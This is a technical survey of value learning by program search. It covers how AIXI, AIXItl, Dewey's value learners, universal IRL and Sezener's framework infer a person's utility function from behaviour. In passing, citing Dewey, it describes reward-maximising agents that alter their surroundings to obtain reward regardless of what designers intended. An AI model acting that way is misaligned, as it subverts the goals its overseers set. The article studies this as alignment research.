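# Inferring a human utility function by searching through time-bounded programs

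## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Inferring a utility function by program search is a proposal from the theory of artificial intelligence for teaching a machine what a person values. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more the person wants that outcome. Nobody can write down their own utility function in full, so researchers try to infer it from what people do, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Program search does this by brute force, trying every short program as a possible utility function and checking which ones explain the behaviour. The method comes from AIXItl, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's computable version of an ideal agent. As with AIXItl, the run time grows exponentially with the length of the programs.

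The procedure starts with a record of a person's choices and what the person had observed before each one. It lists every program up to a chosen length bound of l bits and treats each as a candidate utility function, which takes a description of an outcome and outputs a number. It discards any program still running after t steps, the time bound. It then passes each remaining candidate through a planner, which is a rule that turns a utility function and a set of observations into a choice, and keeps the candidates for which the planner's choices fit the recorded ones. If several fit, it gives more weight to the shorter ones.

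### Utility functions over outcomes and over histories

Suppose a person can have coffee, tea or nothing at breakfast. One candidate utility function assigns these options 5, 2 and 0, and another assigns them 5, 4 and 0. Both predict coffee over tea and tea over nothing, so no record of simple choices among the three options can distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the person chooses between tea and a coin flip for coffee or nothing. The flip is worth 2.5 on average under both functions, so someone with the first function takes the flip, since tea is worth only 2, while someone with the second takes the tea, which is worth 4. The order of the numbers is enough to predict choices between guaranteed outcomes, but predicting choices between gambles also requires their spacing, which can't be determined from a record without gambles.

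The value of an outcome often depends on what came before it. The third coffee of the morning is worth less than the first, and a person may care whether they got money by keeping a promise or by breaking one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) therefore defines a utility function over whole histories. A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$, and the utility function $u$ assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. For an agent with a single goal, for example, $u$ equals 1 at the step where the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step.

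A history in this sense records only what the agent did and saw, but people also care about things they do not see. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives even when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates their happiness from his mental model of the house. He proposes that artificial agents compute utility in two steps, first inferring a model of the environment from the history and then calculating utility from that model. In program search, a candidate that values the dogs' happiness must contain a way of working out where the dogs are or get one from somewhere else, and either way the program for "the dogs are happy" is much longer than the phrase suggests.

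It is also not obvious that people have utility functions. In *Literature Review*, a survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, Turchin and Denkenberger report Kaj Sotala's complaints about the model: it handles inner conflict badly, leaves out the person's experience, does not represent changing values, and gives no way to extend existing values to new situations. Defining the utility function over histories instead of outcomes addresses the complaint about changing values, because the function can then give the same meal a high number in one decade and a low one in the next. It does not help extend values to new situations, so any such extension has to come from the preference for short programs.

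### Programs, and why they need a cut-off

A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if a description of that machine is written on its tape. The description is a program, stored as a string of bits. Anything a person could write in an ordinary programming language has an equivalent among these strings, so a list of all bit strings up to some length contains a program for every computable utility function that can be expressed within that length.

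The list contains $2^k$ strings of k bits, so the total from k = 0 (the empty string) to k = l is $2^{l+1} - 1$. That is 15 strings for l = 3, about two million for l = 20, and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for l = 100. Most of them can't be run as programs, but the search has to try them to find that out.

Some of the junk programs never halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them in advance. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether the run would ever finish. Someone could then use it to write a second program that takes a program as input, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and loops forever if the answer is yes or halts if the answer is no. Given its own text, the second program would halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist. Telling whether a program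 will halt, known as the halting problem, is hard even for some ordinary-looking candidates. For example, a candidate might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and return its utility only when it finds one. Whether it ever returns anything depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been an open problem since 1742.

The time bound t avoids this by discarding every program that doesn't finish within t steps, so the search is certain to end. But this also discards a program that would have given a perfect answer at step t + 1, and the output doesn't show whether a discarded program would have finished later or run forever.

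### Why shorter programs count for more

With enough programs on the list, many will fit any finite record of choices. Some will do so by storing the record as a table and returning arbitrary numbers for everything else. Program search deals with these by preferring short programs. This preference is based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the flips themselves. A table of past choices likewise gets longer with each new entry, while a rule that covers the choices stays the same length.

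The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced, turns this into probabilities. It gives a program of k bits the weight $2^{-k}$, so a 40-bit candidate starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 50-bit one. To keep the total weight finite, Hibbard uses the standard solution, a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If every bit string counted as a program, the $2^k$ strings of length k would together weigh 1 for every k, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. On a prefix machine, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the total never exceeds 1. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet the prefix condition, and their weights add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The condition also reduces the number of valid programs below $2^{l+1} - 1$, which becomes an upper limit.

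Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, again because of the halting problem. Confirming that no shorter program prints a given string would require waiting for all the shorter programs to finish, and some never will. A version with a time bound is computable, but it ignores short programs that run too slowly.

### AIXI in one formula

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, and it combines the universal prior with planning. It acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action $a_k$ and gets back an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and this goes on until its last cycle, m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the choice of action in one line, which reads as follows in a slightly shorter notation:

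$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-|q|}$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ together, and $|q|$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits. Each program $q$ is a possible environment, and $Q$ is the set of programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_m$. The rightmost sum adds up the weights of these programs under the universal prior. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The alternating maxima and sums are a search through a game tree, in which the agent picks its best action at its own moves and averages over the environment's possible responses at the others. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because a program that contradicts what has already happened drops out of the sum.

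For example, suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while going right gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left. If the reward for going right in the second environment rises to 5, the expected reward for going right becomes 1.0 and AIXI goes right, even though it still considers the first environment four times as likely.

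Nobody can run AIXI because the real sum runs over infinitely many programs. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, meaning that a machine could produce better and better approximations that eventually settle on the right action, but there is no general way to know when they have settled. AIXItl limits the programs' length and running time, which makes it computable, though Hutter concedes that it is still intractable.

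AIXI receives its reward as an input from outside, so it has no utility function to infer, and an observer can't read such an input off a person. To use AIXI as a model of someone, one has to replace the rewards with a utility function. Hibbard does this by writing a general agent as $\Pi(\rho, u, w, A, O)$, with a prior $\rho$ over environments, a utility function $u$ over histories, a discount $w$ on the future, and sets of possible actions and observations. AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ is the universal prior and $u$ returns the latest reward. The forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* makes a similar substitution in Hutter's own formula and also lets the agent's horizon go to infinity. Program search fixes everything in Hibbard's expression except $u$ and looks for the $u$ that makes the agent behave like the person.

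The proposal uses the same bit strings and weights as AIXI, but its programs represent candidate utility functions rather than environments. An environment program makes predictions that can turn out false, while a utility function yields predictions only when combined with a planner. If the planner is wrong, the search will reject good candidates and keep bad ones.

### Where the proposal comes from

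Daniel Dewey set out the general idea in *Learning What to Value* in 2011. He was arguing against agents that maximise a reward signal, because, as Hibbard summarises the point, such agents will alter their surroundings to get the reward whether or not they achieve what their designers meant. Dewey's alternative was the value learner. The LessWrong article *Value learning* quotes the core of it: the agent does not start with one utility function but with a pool of them, and it assigns each a probability given its interaction history. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains how the agent then acts. It goes through every possible future history and weighs it twice, by how likely the action is to bring that future about and by how probable each utility function would be if that future came to pass. In symbols, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

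$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h).$$

The post's example is a drone that brings someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone estimates a 70 per cent chance that the person wants the sandwich at work, and that a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Flying straight to work is then worth 0.7. If asking first reduces the value by 0.1 but ensures that the drone delivers to the right place, asking is worth 0.9. The drone asks because the formula uses the probabilities it will have after the answer, not the ones it has now.

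Dewey's scheme requires designers to supply $P(u \mid h)$, a rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function. Program search is one way to supply it. The programs are the candidates, the universal prior sets their starting probabilities, and the evidence is how well each program fits the person's choices.

An early and very simple version of this idea appeared on LessWrong around 2012, in a post by a user called nigerweiss titled *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers*. It describes plugging an unknown utility function into a clean optimiser such as AIXI, then searching for the simplest function that best explains what humans do given what they perceive. The search has no length or time bound. Nigerweiss goes on to reject the idea because AIXI makes no mistakes of its own, so anything foolish in human behaviour has to be explained by the utility function. This objection would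 hold even with unlimited computing power. For example, someone might give the same sum to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand. Most people would call that a failure to take in large numbers, but if the person is modelled as a perfect planner, it can only mean that they see almost no value in the other 198,000 birds. Nigerweiss lists confirmation bias, hindsight bias, the halo effect and limited intelligence among the things that would become goals in the inferred function. The preference for simplicity does not help much, because these errors are systematic. Encoding a bias adds a fixed number of bits to a candidate function but improves its fit every time the bias appears.

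Nigerweiss proposed handicapping the optimiser: restrict its search, make it use evidence badly, build in every bias that psychologists have documented, add a human-like impatience about the future, and then run the inference again. This should yield a cleaner utility function, but any bias missing from the list would still end up in it, perhaps permanently. One could instead learn the biases from data, by paying a representative sample of people to pursue simple, known goals under close surveillance and observing their mistakes. Nigerweiss doubted that this could ever be complete, arguing that if human decision-making can depend on the whole state of the brain, one should not trust a model of it that rests on less data than the brain's own entropy, estimated in the post at tens of petabytes. That requirement seems too strict, at least for anyone who accepts the universal prior, since a decision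 process with a short description can be identified from far less data. It is unclear whether the human decision process has a short description. Nigerweiss thought that learning the biases from the whole internet, without any known goals, was intractable, and asked readers for suggestions.

Academic versions followed. *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. It cites most of the work behind the idea: Solomonoff's induction, Hutter's book on AIXI, Ng and Russell's algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, Dewey's value learners, and Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. The "universal IRL" of Orseau and co-authors (2018) inverts AIXI by inferring the goal from behaviour.

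The idea of using AIXItl came from a forum discussion about why inferring human goals remains hard even with unlimited data. One participant suggested modelling people as AIXItl with an unknown utility function, so that the planner has limits of its own. Limited computing power, rather than a wish to be wrong, then explains a person's wrong answer to a very hard sum. This partly answers nigerweiss's objection, but only for mistakes that come from too little computation, and the participant admitted that AIXItl probably errs in different ways from people. The participant also conceded that the approach depends heavily on the prior, which has to favour planners that are fast and roughly right over ones that are slow or hopeless.

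## How AIXItl searches through bounded programs

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and shorten the sum over environments. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with this approach. He keeps only the environment programs of at most l bits that finish within t steps, and weights them by length as before:

$$\xi^{tl}(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\rho:\ \ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n})$$

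Each $\rho$ is a program that computes the probability of a sequence of observations and rewards $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, given the agent's actions. As $l$ and $t$ grow, this time-limited mixture approaches the one AIXI uses. The restriction does little harm when the environment is easy to compute, as in many problems of classifying examples or minimising a function. It is less suitable for a game against a sophisticated opponent, or for the chemistry of large biological molecules, where the environment takes a lot of computation.

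To choose an action, the agent looks ahead h cycles. Hutter writes Y for the set of possible actions and X for the set of possible inputs, so there are $|Y|^h |X|^h$ possible futures, and the time per cycle is

$$O(|Y|^h\,|X|^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t).$$

With two possible actions and two possible inputs per cycle, looking ahead ten cycles gives about a million futures, before counting the factor of $2^l$ for the programs.

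Hutter calls this agent practically useless, and the factor $2^l$ is only one reason. An agent that already knew the right environment program would search the same futures by brute force, so the mixture agent takes $2^l$ times as long to match a brute-force planner. In chess, a brute-force planner examines every continuation and plays very badly if it has to move in a reasonable time. Even without the factor $2^l$, the guarantee would only cover comparisons with such planners. The mixture agent also restarts its calculation in every cycle, and Hutter doubts that any practically interesting system works that way.

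### Programs that rate themselves

AIXItl avoids the problem by treating each program as a complete agent, rather than as a possible environment, as the mixture does. Each program reads the history so far and outputs the next action. It can plan by any method that fits into l bits and t steps per cycle, and it can keep intermediate results from one cycle to the next. AIXItl runs all the programs and takes the action of the best one instead of averaging over them. Hutter calls this a "best vote" and had already described it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

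This requires a way to tell which program is best. The ideal measure is the reward that a program p can expect if it chooses every action from the current cycle k to the last cycle m:

$$V_{km}^{p\xi} = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,\big(r_k + \cdots + r_m\big)$$

The sum runs over all environments q that agree with the history and uses the rewards p would collect in each. This sum is uncomputable for the same reason AIXI is, so AIXItl requires each program to print an estimate of its own value, $w_k$, alongside its action.

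Suppose that ten cycles remain, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Program A would earn 7 on average and prints a rating of 6, while program B would earn only 2 but prints 10. If AIXItl simply took the highest rating, it would follow B, and a program that did little more than print 10 could outrank any serious one. Hutter prevents this with a condition called valid approximation, or VA(p), which holds if p's rating never exceeds p's true value, that is, if $w_k \le V_{km}^{p\xi}$ in every cycle and after every possible history. B fails this condition. A meets it, as does a program C that would earn 9 but always prints 0. AIXItl would still prefer A to C, because it favors the valid program with the higher rating.

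(These figures treat V as an ordinary average. Hutter leaves out the division that would make the weights add up to 1. This rescales all the values equally and does not change their order.)

AIXItl looks for a mathematical proof of VA(p) because no test run can establish it. The true value is uncomputable, and the condition covers histories that may never occur. Proofs of VA(p) exist for some good programs because a computer can approximate the best achievable value from below. A program can run this approximation for a fixed number of steps, then print the result as its rating, along with the corresponding action. The true value is never lower than this rating, so the program does not overrate itself. With enough steps, the rating gets as close as desired to the best achievable value, though the number of steps may be enormous.

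A program can also reason about environments without running them. Hutter gives the example of a short, slow program that computes the digits of π and has a longer but faster equivalent. Short programs carry most of the weight in V, but they may be far too slow to run within t steps. If a fast program can be proved equivalent to a short one, a rating can take the short program's weight into account even if the short program is never run.

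### The nine steps

The full algorithm has a third bound, $l_P$, on the length of the proofs. Hutter gives it in nine steps:

1. Write out every bit string of length $l_P$ and read each one as a possible proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Keep every program p for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
2. Remove every program longer than l bits.
3. Add a cut-off to each remaining program. If it does not print a rating and an action within t steps in some cycle, stop it and give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action for that cycle.
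4. Start the first cycle, k = 1.
5. Run all the programs on the history so far, continuing each one's computation from the previous cycle.
6. Select the program with the highest rating $w_k$.
7. Take the action that this program printed.
8. Receive the next observation and reward.
9. Add 1 to k and return to step 5.

The first three steps happen only once. From then on, AIXItl selects a program again in every cycle, so it may take its first action from one program and its second from another. A program that runs out of time in one cycle can still be selected in the next. Every program receives the actions that AIXItl actually took, because a program that would have chosen different early actions may still have the best plan later.

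### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem covers any program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) no longer than $l_P$. It states that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as p, by which Hutter means that in every cycle, after every history, the rating AIXItl selects is at least as high as p's. This is true because p survives the first two steps and the cut-off never affects it, so it is among the programs compared in step 6, where AIXItl selects the highest rating.

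The theorem also gives three costs:

| Cost | Order of growth | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Size of AIXItl's own program | $O(\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P))$ | A fixed text plus the three bounds, written as binary numbers |
| Set-up time | $O(l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P})$ | $2^{l_P}$ strings, each taking on the order of $l_P^2$ steps to check as a proof |
| Time per cycle | $O(2^l \cdot t)$ | Up to $2^l$ programs, each running for at most t steps |

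The factor $|Y|^h |X|^h$ disappears because the programs now do any looking ahead themselves, within their t steps. A program that plays chess by clever shortcuts can therefore compete, which was impossible in the mixture. But AIXItl adds a set-up time, which usually accounts for most of the total running time by far. A proof of VA(p) has to mention p, so $l_P$ must be larger than l, typically much larger. Hutter concedes that the set-up takes far longer than all the cycles together, for any reasonable number of cycles. The factor $2^l$ alone is too large for a direct implementation, according to the web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical.

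The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because it compares programs' ratings, not their rewards. Program C above would earn more reward than A, yet AIXItl follows A and the theorem still holds. Hutter accepts that some programs may find good actions quickly but need unreasonably long to justify them with a high rating. He doubts that a sophisticated program could produce good actions without any justification, but admits that the justification might not translate into an estimate of future reward. A chess player, for instance, may have good reasons for a move without being able to prove a lower bound on the expected score.

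Switching between programs causes another difficulty. A rating of 6 means that a program will earn at least 6 on average if it stays in control until the end. AIXItl may replace it in the next cycle with a program that has a higher rating but a lower true value, leaving the first program's plan unfinished. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. He expects little trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, since a new program can take over between them.

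The theorem also does not cover programs for which VA(p) is true but has no proof, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that this can exclude every program. Leike uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as the formal logic, and considers a program q that lists the consequences of the axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem this cannot be proved from the axioms. Leike then modifies the universal Turing machine so that in cycle k it first runs q for k steps and, if q halts, prints a rating of 2, above the maximum possible value of 1. Since q never halts, the modified machine behaves exactly like the original. But a proof of VA(p) for any program p would also prove that q never halts, so no such proof exists.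 AIXItl therefore has no programs to choose from, however large t, l and $l_P$ are.

Hutter's theorem allows this machine, though nobody would choose it except to construct a problem case. The theorem holds for it only because there are no provable programs to compare AIXItl with.

Researchers disagree about whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its bounds grow. Hutter expected that it would "in some sense". Leike writes that it does not, calls it "needlessly complicated", and prefers a simpler approximation based on his work with Hutter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, had shown that AIXI is not limit-computable, contrary to Hutter's earlier description. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, so successive approximations may never settle on one of them. An agent that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best value is limit-computable,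 and one can stop its computation at any point and use the current answer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take a position between the two. They write that AIXItl converges under certain conditions, depending on the strength of the proof system. This fits with Leike's example, in which the proof system is too weak for the chosen machine.

### What carries over to a search for values

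A search for utility functions can use AIXItl's list of programs and its cut-off almost unchanged, treating the programs as utility functions instead of agents. The factor $2^l$ remains because the search still has to try every string. The cut-off can be avoided by using a programming language in which every program finishes. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) does this for agents and also removes the limit on program length. The same kind of language could express candidate utility functions, although they may still take a very long time to finish.

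The search also depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a bad choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically, for example by making all actions look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. In a search for values, this choice affects which candidates fall within the length bound and which get the most weight.

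AIXItl's ratings do not carry over to a search for values. In AIXItl, every program estimates the same quantity, the reward it can expect, and that reward comes from outside. Hutter explains that the reward is included because humans will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. AIXItl therefore assumes that someone is already scoring what happens. A search for values has only a record of choices, from which it tries to infer the scoring rule.

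The search can't select the candidate utility function that outputs the highest numbers. In the breakfast example, a candidate that assigns 5 to coffee, 2 to tea and 0 to nothing describes the same preferences as one that assigns 500, 200 and 0, since multiplying every number by 100 changes no choice, even between gambles. Selecting for high numbers would favour the second candidate for no reason, and would favour a candidate that assigns a million to everything over both. Valid approximation can't fix this, because it checks that a program's rating doesn't exceed a true value defined independently of the program, and a candidate's numbers have no such true value.

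The search instead has to keep the candidates that reproduce the person's choices. This removes the need for proofs about ratings, and so avoids AIXItl's set-up time, the largest part of its computation. But ties become more serious, because two candidates that fit the record equally well may disagree about choices the person has not yet faced, and following the wrong one could produce outcomes the person does not want. In AIXItl, two programs with the same rating have the same lower bound on future reward, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

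The ratings are used again if AIXItl is the planner, as in the forum proposal to model people as AIXItl with an unknown utility function. Hutter saw a resemblance to human thinking, because people also consider several reactions, estimate the consequences of each as well as they can in the time available, and choose the best. However, people do not prove their estimates or search through every short program.

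Wyeth and Hutter develop the theory of AIXI with a utility function in place of rewards, and find that their result on AIXItl's convergence extends to this case under similar conditions. However, some utility functions have no best plan, which leaves the planner with no choice to compare with the person's. In one of their examples, an agent receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step t, and nothing if it never does. The agent should act at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. A fixed last cycle removes the problem, since the agent can wait until then to act. Without one, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, roughly meaning that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total.

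A planner of this kind also reintroduces the search for proofs. It would have to repeat the set-up for every candidate utility function on the list, because a rating that is safe under one may be too high under another.

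## Specifying the search: candidates, planner and test of fit

Before running the search, a designer has to decide what the candidates take as input, which planner turns them into choices, which programs the bounds limit, how to measure fit, and what to return if several candidates pass. Two published designs settle most of these points. Sezener's framework searches for a person's reward function and decision process together. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents universal inverse reinforcement learning (universal IRL) as part of a way to judge whether a system pursues goals or merely reacts to its inputs. Neither design has hard bounds on length and time, so a designer has to add them. The forum proposal to model people as AIXItl is much sketchier, but it is the only one of the three that deals with a person's limited ability to reason.

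### What a candidate takes as input

The simplest candidates take an outcome as input, as in the breakfast example. They work well when every recorded choice is between a few listed options whose value doesn't depend on the past. Otherwise the candidates need to take histories as input.

Wyeth and Hutter define a rigorous class of utility functions on histories. Each function u assigns a non-negative number to every history, finite or infinite, and has to be continuous, which guarantees that a best plan exists. For an infinite history h, continuity means that

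$$u(h) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{h' \sqsupseteq h_{1:n}} u(h') = \lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{h' \sqsupseteq h_{1:n}} u(h'),$$

where h′ ranges over all histories that start with the first n steps of h. In other words, the gap between the best and worst utility still possible shrinks to nothing as the history goes on.

A time bound makes candidates continuous. A program that runs for at most t steps can read at most t symbols of a history, so nothing later can affect its output. The point where it stops reading serves as a fixed last cycle. The disadvantage is that the candidate ignores everything after that point. For a candidate to take account of a whole life, t must be at least the length of that life's description.

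The candidates also need a rule for histories that end, because people make choices that risk their lives. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the environment ends before paying. The reward at step k is multiplied by $2^{-k}$. If nothing counts after the end, always taking action 1 is worth 1 in total and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. One can instead interpret the ending as a gap in the agent's predictions and assume the worst rewards that could follow. The lowest reward here is 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3. A person who keeps taking action 2 therefore fits these rewards only under the second interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that such gaps generally correspond to death, so the designer has to choose an interpretation.

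World states are the third option, and the forum proposal uses them. They suit people who care about things they can't see, such as Hibbard's dogs in the kitchen, but they require a format for describing the world. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) points out that AIXI provides no such format, because its environment models are arbitrary programs without states that anyone could assign a value to. Two programs might predict the same observations even though one stores the dogs' location in a single variable and the other spreads it over thousands of bits. The designer therefore has to fix a format in advance, and no candidate can assign value to anything the format leaves out.

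Histories seem the better default because the record is already in that form, and a candidate can contain its own model of the world if the length bound is large enough.

### From perfect planners to biased ones

A perfect maximiser always takes an action with the highest expected utility. In universal IRL, a candidate u gives a number between 0 and 1 at every step of a history. If $h_{<k}$ is the history before step k, the value of taking action $a_k$ next is

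$$V_u(h_{<k}, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h_{1:k}) + \gamma \max_{a'} V_u(h_{1:k}, a')\,\big].$$

The expectation is taken over possible future observations, and the discount γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. Calculating the expectation requires a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues allow the model to be either the known environment or a mixture of possible environments that the agent updates as it learns. When the agent is a person, the model represents what the person believed, and the designer has to supply it.

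With a perfect maximiser, one careless click in a record of ten thousand choices can eliminate the right candidate. Orseau and colleagues therefore use an ε-greedy planner, which makes random slips. If A is the set of possible actions and $A_k^*$ the set of best ones at step k, the planner takes action $a_k$ with probability

$$\pi_{u,\varepsilon}(a_k \mid h_{<k}) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)/|A_k^*| & \text{if } a_k \in A_k^* \\[2pt] \varepsilon/(|A|-|A_k^*|) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

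With two options and ε = 0.05, the planner takes the better one 95 per cent of the time. Unlike people, it is as likely to make a mistake on an easy choice as on a hard one.

The forum proposal illustrates this with a person who must say whether a very distant digit of π is even, and who will lose a foot if the answer is wrong. The person answers wrongly. A perfect maximiser who wanted to keep the foot would have answered correctly, so if the planner is a perfect maximiser, the person must have wanted to lose the foot, at least when asked a maths question. An ε-greedy planner makes this conclusion less certain but doesn't reverse it. With ε = 0.05, a wrong answer is still 19 times as likely from someone who wants to lose the foot as from someone who wants to keep it. If the same person also declines a direct offer to shoot their own foot off, that is 19 to 1 evidence in the other direction,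 and the two observations cancel out.

A bounded reasoner cannot compute the digit and has to guess. It answers wrongly half the time regardless of what it wants, so a wrong answer is no evidence of how it values feet. Declining the direct offer takes no calculation, so it still counts fully as evidence. With this kind of planner, most of the evidence about values comes from easy choices.

The formal version has a set W of worlds, a set U of utility functions that assign numbers to worlds, and sets O and A of things the person can observe and do. A bounded reasoner is any function $c: U \times O \to A$ that takes a utility function and an observation and returns an action. AIXItl with particular bounds is one example, and an existing reinforcement learning system is another. The machine starts with a joint prior Π over reasoners, utility functions, worlds, and what it and the person will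 see and do. As it makes observations, it rules out whatever contradicts them and rescales the rest. The utility function it attributes to the person is the average

$$u_h(w) = \sum_{o,\,c,\,u} \Pi\big(o, a(o), c, u\big)\, u(w),$$

where a(o) is what the person does after observing o. The machine then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The proposal's author admits that the result depends mostly on the prior Π, but does not supply one. Another participant in the discussion replied that finding one is the open problem.

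AIXItl is also an awkward choice for the π example. A program with the right answer written into it doesn't need time to compute the digit, and AIXItl could accept this program if some proof within the bound $l_P$ established its rating. So whether AIXItl gets the digit right depends on how long it can search for proofs beforehand, as well as on its time per cycle. People have no equivalent of this earlier proof search, so a simpler bounded reasoner would probably be a better model.

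Some human errors are systematic and have little to do with difficulty. For example, many people prefer $15 in eleven days to $10 in ten days, but take $10 today over $15 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of this pattern, divides a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. With k = 1, $15 in eleven days is worth 1.25 and $10 in ten days is worth 0.91, so the person waits for the $15. But $15 tomorrow is worth 7.5 and $10 today is worth 10, so the person takes the $10. A planner that discounts this way explains both choices with a utility function that values more money more highly. If the planner does not discount this way, the candidate utility function has to include a special liking for money today.

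Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build planners that deviate systematically from optimal behaviour and use them to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from the same choices. Inferring beliefs also makes the method depend less on those the designer supplies. For example, someone who walks to a closed café may have wanted coffee and been wrong about the opening hours. The researchers also gave people the same observations as their model and asked them to infer the preferences. These people also explained choices by systematic deviations, and seemed to allow for them when inferring what someone wanted, so this kind of planner at least resembles the one people use to understand each other.

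As with nigerweiss's handicapped optimiser, someone has to list the biases in advance. A bounded reasoner might cover some of these cases without a list. One participant in the forum discussion suggested that people may choose one thing in advance and another at the time because it takes effort to work out what their future self will want. Limited thinking would then explain the $10 and $15 choices, although it's not clear that it would predict them as precisely as a discount formula does.

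### What the length and time bounds apply to

An "AIXItl-style" search can put its bounds on the utility function, on the person's reasoning, or on both. If the bounds apply to the utility function, the designer chooses a single planner for all the candidates. If they apply to the person's reasoning, as in the forum proposal, they help explain the person's behaviour, and the search has to infer their size. For example, two people may want the same things but have different bounds because one can multiply four-digit numbers in their head and the other can only multiply two-digit ones.

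A designer who limits the running time of both the utility program and the planner has to give the planner a higher limit. A planner that compares a thousand possible futures has to run the utility program a thousand times, so if each run can take t steps, the planner needs a limit of at least 1,000t. If both limits were t, the planner could not evaluate even two futures under the slowest candidates, and the search would reject those candidates because the planner ran out of time.

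Sezener searches both parts jointly. A reward program $p_R$ reads each observation and outputs a reward, and an agent program $p_A$ reads the observation and the reward and outputs an action. The environment responds with the next observation, and so on. To score a reward program, Sezener adds up the weights of all agent programs that reproduce the recorded actions exactly when combined with it:

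$$m(p_R \mid a_{1:n}, o_{1:n}) = \sum_{p_A:\; p_A(p_R(o_{1:n}),\, o_{1:n}) = a_{1:n}} 2^{-(\ell(p_R)+\ell(p_A))}$$

The exponent adds the two lengths because Sezener assumes that the prior probabilities are independent. Dividing each score by the total over all reward programs turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a 30-bit reward program reproduces the record with either of two agent programs, of 50 and 52 bits. Its score is $2^{-80} + 2^{-82}$, or $1.25 \times 2^{-80}$. A 35-bit reward program that reproduces the record with a single 44-bit agent program scores $2^{-79}$, or $2 \times 2^{-80}$. The second reward program is longer but 1.6 times as probable, because it can be paired with a shorter description of how the person decides.

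In this formula the agent program receives rewards but can't inspect the reward program. It can learn that coffee is rewarding by drinking some, but it can't directly evaluate an outcome it has never experienced. People often choose between such outcomes, for example when deciding whether to have a first child. Sezener offers a variant, closer to the planners described above, in which $p_A$ also takes the program $p_R$ itself as an input.

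The framework drops most of the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning. The environment can change over time and be partly hidden from the person, the next state can depend on the distant past, and the person can be far from optimal. Sezener argues that assuming optimal behaviour would ignore the whole literature on cognitive biases. The agent program can contain any bias, so nobody has to list them. But the agent program can also reproduce the record without using the rewards, in which case the record provides no evidence about the reward program.

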